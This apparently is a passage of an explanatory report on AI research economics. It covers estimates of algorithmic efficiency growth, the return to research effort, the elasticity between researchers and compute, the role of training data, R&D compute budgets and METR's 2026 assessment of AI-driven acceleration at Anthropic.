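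This remainder includes the effect of anything that raises the score without adding compute, such as better training data or practice on questions that resemble the test. It also includes errors in estimates of compute. If outsiders believe the 2025 model used four times the compute of its predecessor, they will attribute 4 points to compute and conclude that efficiency only doubled.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this reasoning to 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They measured capability by loss, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next piece of a text. Leaving out constants that depend on the test, their main equation is:

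loss = 1/N^p + 1/D^q

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, and D is the amount of training text. The exponents p and q describe how quickly the loss falls as each one grows. Ho and colleagues represented better methods by multiplying N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the model's publication date. In the formula, a newer model performs as if it were larger and trained on more text. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the growth rate of efficiency is the sum of the two factors' growth rates.

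"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months. Efficiency therefore grew 2.8-fold a year, which other researchers usually round to 3. The 95% interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to efficiency growth of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Even so, growth in compute contributed more to the improvement in language models than better methods did.

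Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of the equation. A few let p and q differ between designs or change over time, which would mean that better methods help large models more than small ones. These versions predicted the performance of models outside the sample almost as well as the main version, so the data couldn't rule out this possibility.

### Why the estimates run from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year

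Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because each developer trained its family with nearly the same methods. Comparing this effect with the growth of time horizons since 2019, they estimated that efficiency rose about 3.5-fold a year. The estimate relies on a small sample of two families, and the benefit of extra compute leveled off somewhat among the largest models.

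In February 2026, Anson Ho, who co-led the 2024 study, estimated the efficiency gain at about 10-fold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. This is a best guess from a review of the evidence, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated much smaller gains from experiments and found that the gain depends on the size of the training run.

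| Source | Growth in efficiency per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | about 3× | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | All training, 2019–2025 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | All training, recent years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | 1.5× | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest runs | 2.5× | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from differences in what they cover. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers use methods such as reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. The loss that Ho and colleagues measured reflects only pretraining, so it misses improvements in post-training, which can be large. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a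 10-fold increase in pretraining compute, though reasoning models cost much more to run.

Much of the remaining variation between estimates comes from limited data. The error bars on the estimates Epoch AI collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some of the estimates come from fitting a line to a few models that reached the same score with less and less compute, and one such line implied a gain of 30,000-fold a year. The 2024 study used far more models but assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the study's growth rate up to nine times too high.

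Another difficulty is that most benchmarks are soon saturated. To compare models over longer periods, Epoch AI put 38 benchmarks on one scale. It fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models with a formula in which each score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. This puts old and new models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI keeps an updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

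Despite these problems, several separate approaches produce similar estimates. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 but does much better on a general-knowledge test. From this comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency rose 2-fold to 5-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a guess of about 4-fold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about 3-fold based on the falling prices of open models.

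The companies know how much compute they used, but outsiders have to estimate it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He added that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outsiders have typically overestimated the compute behind them. If these overestimates have grown over time, public estimates of efficiency growth are too low, as in the example above. Kaplan's account supports the higher figures in the table, but "dominated" isn't a growth rate, and his statements about compute cover only one company.

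### Staff growth and the return to research

Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of staff growth at the leading AI companies. Epoch AI found that their total staff grew about two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Whitfill and Wu found the same range for OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2024.

With growth this fast, it is safer to calculate the return to research, r, from logarithms than from simple percentages:

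r = log(yearly growth factor of efficiency) / log(yearly growth factor of effort)

A threefold rise is 1.58 doublings. If efficiency triples in a year while effort doubles, r is therefore about 1.6.

| Efficiency grows each year by | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3× | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10× | 3.3 | 2.1 |

These values range from well below the threshold of 1 to well above it. Uncertainty about efficiency affects them more than uncertainty about staff growth. The highest efficiency estimate gives an r almost six times that of the lowest, while r differs by a factor of 1.6 between the two staff estimates. With the 2.5-fold figure for the largest training runs, r is 1.3 or 0.8, depending on the staff estimate.

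Cunningham and colleagues use 3-fold growth for both efficiency and effort, which gives an r of 1, but their measure of effort includes computing as well as people. Dividing growth rates may also overstate r, as it did for Stockfish, if AI research hasn't reached a steady state.

The dates don't match well either, because the 3-fold efficiency estimate covers 2012 to 2023, mostly before the hiring boom in the staff figures. The estimate also covers the whole field, including universities and companies that published their methods. Leading companies benefited from that outside work, so some of the efficiency growth came from people they didn't employ.

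#### Why total staff is a poor measure of researchers

An AI company that starts selling products needs salespeople, lawyers and customer support staff as well as researchers. Suppose that in one year its total staff triples from 1,000 to 3,000, while its research staff doubles from 500 to 1,000. If efficiency also triples, r is 1.0 when calculated from total staff and 1.6 when calculated from researchers alone.

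Total staff counts could also understate the growth in research work. A company might fill its sales team early and then put most of its new hires into research. Outside contractors who write training questions don't count as staff, although their work can make models better.

Even an accurate count of researchers would not settle how to compare them. Someone who keeps a computing cluster running contributes differently from someone who designs a new kind of model, and a new graduate may add less than a veteran. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish staff numbers by seniority, separating researchers from engineers, so that economists can treat these groups as different inputs.

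### Methods whose benefits grow with compute

So far, this section has used a single number for each year's efficiency. That works only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, but some methods save much more in large ones.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example based on mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a model processes each piece of text. Suppose this design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in runs of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in runs of 10^25. A company that adopts it at the smaller size and then scales up to the larger will see the gain rise from 1.1-fold to 4-fold without any further discovery. Measured in doublings, 93% of the final gain appears only because compute grew.

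How much of the gain to credit to researchers or to compute depends on which one is removed in the comparison. Without the design, the company's largest runs would have needed four times the compute to do as well, so all of the gain depended on research. But if compute had stayed at 10^20 operations, the design would have produced a gain of only 10%. The second comparison applies to a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research while the supply of chips stays fixed, so an r calculated from the fourfold gain would be too high for that case.

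#### Experiments on old and new designs

To study past efficiency gains, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer, replaced its newer components one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the improvements together made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the leading design before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped.

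Adding published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into units brings the total gain to about 76-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. This is far below the total of about 22,000-fold that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the 2024 study.

Researchers looking for the missing gains trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, all with fewer than 30 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. But a modern Transformer's advantage over one that lacked several improvements made since 2017 stayed about the same at every size.

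They extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly the size of notable training runs in 2023:

| Change | Estimated efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× |
| Improvements that help equally at every size | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

The second row refers to the discovery, published in 2022, that developers following an earlier rule had been spending too much of their extra compute on larger models and too little on more text. This mistake wasted more compute as training runs grew. Together, the first two rows account for 88% of the gain, measured in doublings. The total gain of 2.1-fold a year comes from a revised version of the study, while Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 2.5-fold.

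#### How the choice of baseline changes the trend

The same results show that a trend in efficiency can depend entirely on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models that use the same methods but more compute each year. The models' efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it does not grow relative to an ordinary Transformer, because it is always twice the Transformer's. If staff doubled each year, r would be 0.7 with the LSTM as the baseline and 0 with the Transformer.

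The weakest part of the study is the extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the 352-fold figure depends on a trend seen in small models continuing in runs more than 100,000 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that small errors in the slope could change the result considerably, and that LSTMs might scale better if researchers spent years tuning them, as they have with Transformers. Epoch AI also objects that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent methods can't easily explain.

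Finding these methods may also require growing compute. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Henry Josephson's team at the University of Chicago found that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to discover and confirm. A promising method can look useless in a small test. This is one reason to count experimental compute as part of research effort.

### How much difference frequent measurement makes

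Davidson, who writes for the research organization Forethought, accepts that scale-dependent methods inflate r but argues that the effect is probably small. In the mixture-of-experts example, the company compared its latest models with a design it had abandoned long before, but Davidson expects companies to compare new methods with those of the previous year or even the previous few months.

Suppose a company trained its best 2025 model with 1 × 10^25 operations and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. The table gives Davidson's invented numbers for two ways of measuring the gain between them.

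| | Usual calculation | Compute held at the 2025 level |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used with the 2026 methods | 3 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 |
| Operations the 2025 methods would need to do as well | 10 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Efficiency gain | 3.3× | 2.5× |

The usual calculation uses the 2026 model as the company trained it. The other uses a smaller model trained with the same methods, so that the extra compute can't add to the gain. With these numbers, holding compute fixed lowers r by 24%. That would reduce an r of 1.6 to 1.2, which is still above the threshold, but an r of 1.2 to 0.9, which is below it.

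More frequent comparisons shrink the difference. If compute triples each year, it grows by only about a third in three months, so new methods have little time to benefit from it before the company measures them. Older discoveries mostly cancel out. By 2027, the company would compare its new methods with those of 2026, and both would include mixture of experts. The gain from that design would keep rising with compute, but it would no longer appear in the comparison.

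This argument is stronger for companies' internal figures than for the public estimates. Ho and colleagues fitted one trend to models from an eleven-year period in which compute grew enormously, so their 3-fold figure may include much of the bias. Davidson is also guessing how companies measure efficiency, based on rumors of 10-fold annual gains.

Companies could settle the matter by using their new methods to train models at the previous year's scale and publishing how much compute the old methods would have needed to match them. They already have most of what this requires, since they routinely train small models to predict how large ones will perform. Davidson calls on them to publish these data. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for efficiency estimates at several scales and the training compute of models released since 2024.

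### Better data as a source of efficiency

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that many of the gains described as "algorithmic efficiency" come from better training data rather than cleverer algorithms. The Chinese model Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's developers also used large amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Companies also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write problems and worked answers for training.

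Millidge offered this as an impression from working in the field and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data, using the same compute each time. Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of text and a published method for building and training a model. They trained models on many combinations of method and text with up to 10^19 operations, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

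Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were mostly independent. If they multiply, the total gain over six years was about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, and data contributed about two thirds of the doublings. With research effort doubling each year, r would be about 0.9 including the data gains and 0.3 without them.

These models were very small, and data quality may matter less in large ones, which have more capacity to spare for useless text. Very strict filtering can even hurt a large model by leaving so little text that it has to train on the same pages many times. Patel and Han add that the main contribution of model research may have been to make huge training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A test that holds compute fixed at a low level doesn't measure this contribution.

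Better data may also help explain why the efficiency estimates differ. Ho et al. and Gundlach et al. measured how well models predict ordinary text. Training on exam questions may greatly improve exam scores but do little to improve text prediction. Estimates based on benchmarks would then include data improvements that estimates based on text prediction largely miss. If developers chose the data with the benchmarks in mind, some of the added efficiency may not extend to other tasks.

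Efficiency gains are also harder to measure when a model is trained on another model's output. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a 2019 model that kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, but took only 3% as much compute to train. DistilBERT learned partly by imitating BERT and could not have existed without it, but the 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

If bought data produce much of the gain, research effort should include spending on data. According to Millidge, two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from data work for large AI laboratories. Millidge thinks it plausible that this spending grows 3-fold to 4-fold a year, but has no firm figures. Suppose a company spends three quarters of its research budget on researchers, whose number doubles each year, and the rest on data, purchases of which grow 3.5-fold a year.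 If we weight the two growth rates by their shares of spending, research effort grows 2.3-fold a year. With efficiency growing 3-fold a year, r falls from 1.6 to 1.3.

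## Researchers and computing power at four AI companies, 2014 to 2024

AI companies spend even more on computing than on data, and their computing has grown faster than their staff. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated in 2025 that since late 2022 OpenAI's staff had grown about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year over that period, counting only staff as an input gives an r of 1.3. But some of the progress this credits to staff may have come from the added computing. Because the two inputs grew together, their growth rates alone can't show how much.

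### What happens when only one input grows

The answer depends on how well researchers can make up for a lack of computing. With little computing, they might think harder about which of ten experiments to run. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, and companies respond by using 2% more computing per researcher, σ is 2. Economists call inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

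The usual formula assumes that σ is the same whatever the mix of inputs:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is experimental compute, L is labor, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and labor rises 100-fold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, both exponents are −1, so research effort rises from 1 to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98. The table shows the increase for other values of σ.

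| Elasticity | 100 times the labor | 10,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| 0.83 | 6× | 15× | 32× |
| 1 | 10× | 100× | no limit |
| 2 | 30× | 2,550× | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this to AI systems that can fully replace human researchers. They assumed that better algorithms let the same chips run more of these systems, while experimental compute stays fixed. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as before. If σ is 1, r has to exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 2 with equal weights. If σ is below 1, extra labor eventually stops helping, and progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative. In that case a fixed team of humans would have been enough to keep progress accelerating, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

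### Inferring the elasticity from what companies bought

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, Google's DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek changed their mix of inputs as prices changed. They had 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024, most of them for DeepMind and OpenAI. If a company chooses the cheapest mix for the research it wants to do, the formula implies:

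log(K/L) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute)

Good data were scarce. Staff numbers came from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Wages came from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements for some years, and from job postings, salary websites and news reports for the rest. Whitfill and Wu estimated the price of compute from the rental rate of the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for the chips' speed.

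The companies don't publish how much compute they use for experiments. Whitfill and Wu took Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used for each company's notable models and assumed that experiments used a third as much, at every company and in every year. They based this ratio on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

With these data, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. But an experiment that was informative in 2016 may be far too small to be informative about the models of 2024. They therefore ran a second version that replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

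The same history can support both answers. In an invented example, wages stay the same, the price of a computing operation halves, and the largest training runs become eight times as big. A company doubles its spending on computing per researcher.

| | Raw compute | Frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one unit | halves | rises 4-fold |
| Units per researcher | rise 4-fold | halve |
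| Implied elasticity | 2 | 0.5 |

In the first column, the company shifts its spending toward compute as compute gets cheaper, as one would expect if compute can replace researchers. In the second, it spends more on compute even though compute is getting more expensive, as if its researchers couldn't work without it. The real companies' records differ between the two versions for the same reason.

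Another weakness of the second version is that it fixes experimental compute at a third of training compute, so the number of frontier-scale experiments never changes in the data. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, so the estimate measures how staff numbers varied with relative prices after accounting for training compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio of experimental to training compute changed over time.

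### Corrections to the estimates

The next table gives Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ from their main analysis and their checks.

| Version of the analysis | Raw compute | Frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Using local wages to isolate changes in labor costs | 2.77 | 0.13 |
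| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The last row matches a correction that Whitfill and Wu made after a reader of an early draft objected to their prices. Better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments at a given level of capability, so the price of an experiment had fallen much faster than chip rental rates. When Whitfill and Wu assumed that efficiency doubled every eight months, σ fell to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, which is too close to 1 to tell whether the true value is above or below it. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would mean that 100 times the labor produces about 7 times the research effort. The correction doesn't affect the frontier version, because better algorithms go into the largest training runs as well as the experiments.

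Another reader calculated that the study's method put OpenAI's research computing for 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, when the company had spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. An undercount would change σ if it varied with prices, but not if it was by the same factor every year.

Whitfill and Wu at first leaned toward the frontier version. They reasoned that if the raw-compute version were right, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the answer. Their paper doesn't choose between the two versions. Both researchers later joined Cunningham and colleagues, who call the findings "inconclusive" and say it is still unclear whether bigger training runs require more experimental compute.

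### How much computing goes into research

The ratio of one third also looks doubtful given OpenAI's budget. According to press reports used by Epoch AI, the company spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and $1 billion on research compute, the latter being one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Assuming that it was spread over two years, Epoch AI estimated that research and development computing totaled about $5 billion. It estimated that the final training runs for OpenAI's released models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million.

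About 90% of the money therefore went on something other than final runs, and much of what OpenAI called training must have been experimentation. On these figures, the company spent nine times as much on experimental compute as on final runs, rather than a third as much.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) makes the same comparison for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public.

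| Company and period | Research and development computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, although one might expect companies that follow the leaders to experiment less, since they can copy what works. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

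These are shares of spending. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the operations performed, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Not all of the remainder went to testing ideas, since it also includes generating training data and training models that the companies never released. The division has also been changing. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

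Budgets can also help divide the credit for past progress. If σ is 1 and companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, γ equals compute's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute made up about two thirds of OpenAI's combined spending on compute and researchers' pay. On that basis, total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, and r for both inputs together is about 1.0, compared with 1.3 when only staff count. With compute fixed, r for labor alone is a third of 1.0, or about 0.3, and 100 times the labor would give only 4.6 times the research effort.

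Companies may not balance their inputs so precisely, though. One commenter guessed that Anthropic would gain more from doubling its researchers than from doubling its chips, even though it spent more on chips. A company that is growing fast may be unable to train and manage new people quickly enough, however much it is willing to pay.

### Whether smaller or better experiments can replace computing

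Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that fixed compute need not hold AI research back until late in an acceleration. Abundant AI researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and extrapolate from smaller ones. They could also work on improvements that need little experimental compute, such as better software for using an existing model.

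The essay also disputes the assumption that the number of experiments stays fixed when compute does. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at the same level of capability. Both inputs in the formula then double, so research effort doubles whatever σ is, and the threshold for r returns to 1. This argument depends on efficiency gains helping experiments as much as they help AI labor. It fails if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, because those runs usually grow to use the compute that efficiency gains free up.

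Forethought replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, yet progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against a σ near zero but weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because the number of researchers rose over the same period and could have made up for some of the lost experiments.

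Critics of Forethought's view point to American manufacturing, where one study estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labor and capital at 0.7. At that value, with both inputs weighted equally, unlimited labor would speed up research only five- or sixfold. Forethought considers any ceiling below tenfold implausible for AI and thinks σ probably lies between 0.83 and 1. The factory data compare workforces by size rather than ability. In a survey the essay cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best, a situation nobody has observed. Forethought gives only a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

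The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected experimental compute to be a bottleneck, but thought AI labor could make it possible to learn much more from the same amount of compute. Their estimates of the overall speedup ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold.

The case that compute limits research rests largely on how past discoveries happened. Josephson and the Chicago team found that the biggest advances need a lot of compute to discover and confirm. If they are right, a rapid acceleration on fixed hardware is less likely.

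AI systems would also have to be good at choosing experiments, and those tested in early 2026 mostly weren't. *MLS-Bench* (2026) tested five models on language-model training problems. Each could make three full training runs in the standard version of the test, while in the other version it could divide the compute from two of those runs among experiments of any size. This freedom generally made the results worse. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its budget, while Claude Opus 4.6 used much of its budget and did worse.

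More computing power didn't reliably help either. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) moved OpenAI's Codex agent to much faster chips, and the average review score of its papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26, which the study attributed to poor experiment design. The agents in *ResearchGym* (2026) made most of their gains early and usually leveled off after about nine hours, then spent much of their remaining compute on retries and debugging.

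These agents gained little from extra compute because they used it badly, so the results don't show how much a skilled researcher would gain. The results do suggest that early 2026 models could not make up for scarce compute through better judgment, though newer models may do better.

### Experiments that could measure the elasticity

For now, forecasters have to assume an answer. Whitfill and colleagues treat experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, partly because this simplifies their forecast. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, leaves experimental compute out of the model but acknowledges that a shortage could prevent an acceleration.

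Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that experiments would be more informative than further analysis of historical data. They proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group improved an algorithm. Random assignment would prevent the best researchers from also having the most chips, as they may in a real company. They also suggested testing how well methods developed in small training runs work in large ones. Few organizations could afford such tests at the largest scale.

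Cunningham and colleagues propose giving randomly chosen teams more labor, more compute or both. They suggest AI labor as a cheaper substitute for human researchers. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

Doubling labor alone may be too small a change to settle the question. With equal weights, it raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, 41% if σ is 1 and 46% if σ is 2. Managers can hardly estimate the effect that precisely, and an experiment would need many teams to detect the difference. A 100-fold increase would make the three cases easy to tell apart, but only AI labor could provide it, and the result might not apply to human researchers.

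No company appears to have published an experiment of this kind, and Cunningham and colleagues were still asking for one in September 2026. The nearest evidence comes from tests of AI agents. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared 312 runs and found that, with the same agent and model, runs that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher. But the agents decided how much compute to use, and some may have used more because their search was already going well.

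*RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment in which the experimenter sets an agent's total budget and holds everything else fixed. The agent divides the budget among generating data, training models and evaluating them. By varying the budget at random, the experimenter could measure how much extra resources help. To measure σ, the experimenter would also have to vary the number or ability of the agents separately from the compute available for their experiments.

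## AI companies in 2026: counting AI labor as extra workers or as higher productivity

Without such experiments, most evidence about AI labor comes from the companies' ordinary records, and the same record can show research productivity rising or falling, depending on whether AI labor is counted as workers. Suppose an AI company with 1,000 researchers gains AI labor equal to 3,100 more, and its progress doubles. Progress per human has also doubled. But the effective workforce, which adds AI labor to the human researchers in a common unit, has grown to 4,100, so progress per worker has roughly halved.

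A third option is to count AI labor by its cost, as Bloom and colleagues did with equipment when they divided research spending by a wage. If a company with 1,000 researchers spends as much on running AI as it would on paying 500 more researchers, its research effort has risen by half.

| How the company counts AI labor | Research effort | Progress per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out and counts people | 1,000 | up 100% |
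| By its cost | 1,500 | up 33% |
| By the work it does | 4,100 | down 51% |

Progress per human shows what the company now gets from a staff of 1,000, and progress per unit of cost shows whether the AI was worth paying for. A forecast of what more AI labor would achieve has to start from the last row. If it includes AI labor in the workforce and also uses the doubled progress per human, it counts the AI twice, once as extra workers and again as higher productivity.

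The fall in the last row could reflect duplicated work, an overestimate of the AI labor, or a shortage of computing for experiments, as in the last section, rather than ideas becoming harder to find. In the growth equation, a 4.1-fold rise in effort doubles the rate of progress if λ is 0.49, which means heavy duplication. If λ is 1, the same doubling means that the AI labor was worth only 1,000 researchers and the company overestimated its human equivalent. If the company then doubled its AI labor, progress would speed up by a further 32% if λ is 0.49 and 50% if λ is 1.

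### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to determine whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the data included staff surveys and unreleased models' scores, but that METR didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

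The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale from Epoch AI that combines benchmarks. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks than the original. METR compared the scores' rate of increase since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

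| Estimate | Recent growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1–2.9× |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old rate, making roughly two years of progress in one. METR suggests two possible explanations for the lower 1.4× figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Only the first explanation counts against a doubling at Anthropic.

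Progress was already fast in the comparison period, which began around April 2024, when growth in the best score on Epoch AI's index sped up by 90%. If the two indexes are comparable, Anthropic's recent pace is about 3.6 times the pace before that date. This figure is rough because Epoch AI tracked the best model from any company, not just Anthropic's.

#### What could have caused the acceleration

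METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Compute had supplied part of the earlier progress, so if the total doubled while compute contributed the same as before, the contribution from better methods and data more than doubled. If compute had supplied half of the earlier progress, that contribution tripled. If compute had supplied only a fifth, which would fit Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress dominated, that contribution rose 2.25-fold.

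Hiring could also have contributed, but only if it sped up. When progress is steady, the usual growth in staff only offsets the rising difficulty of research.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably influenced the speedup in late 2025. If the pace of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the added speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate.

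The growth equation can convert this into a number of workers. With no duplication, a pace 1.8 times as fast requires an effective workforce 1.8 times as large, so Anthropic's AI labor would equal 0.8 extra researchers for each human. With λ at 0.5, it would equal 2.2. Both numbers would be higher if compute supplied much of the earlier progress. Both also depend on the workforce being the only research input, so they are a consistency check on other claims about AI labor, not a measurement.

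METR reports that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training without people, although staff saw "signs of life". Most of the benefit therefore came from AI helping people. This makes it harder to treat the AI as a separate group of workers, because the same agents might achieve much less under less able researchers.

#### What Anthropic redacted

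Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted evidence includes details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress, which an outsider would need to calculate r.

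Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on much of the argument, and METR has disclosed some reasons for caution. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also notes that it could lose future access if it criticizes redactions. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety.

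The benchmark evidence covers well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's researchers disagreed somewhat among themselves.

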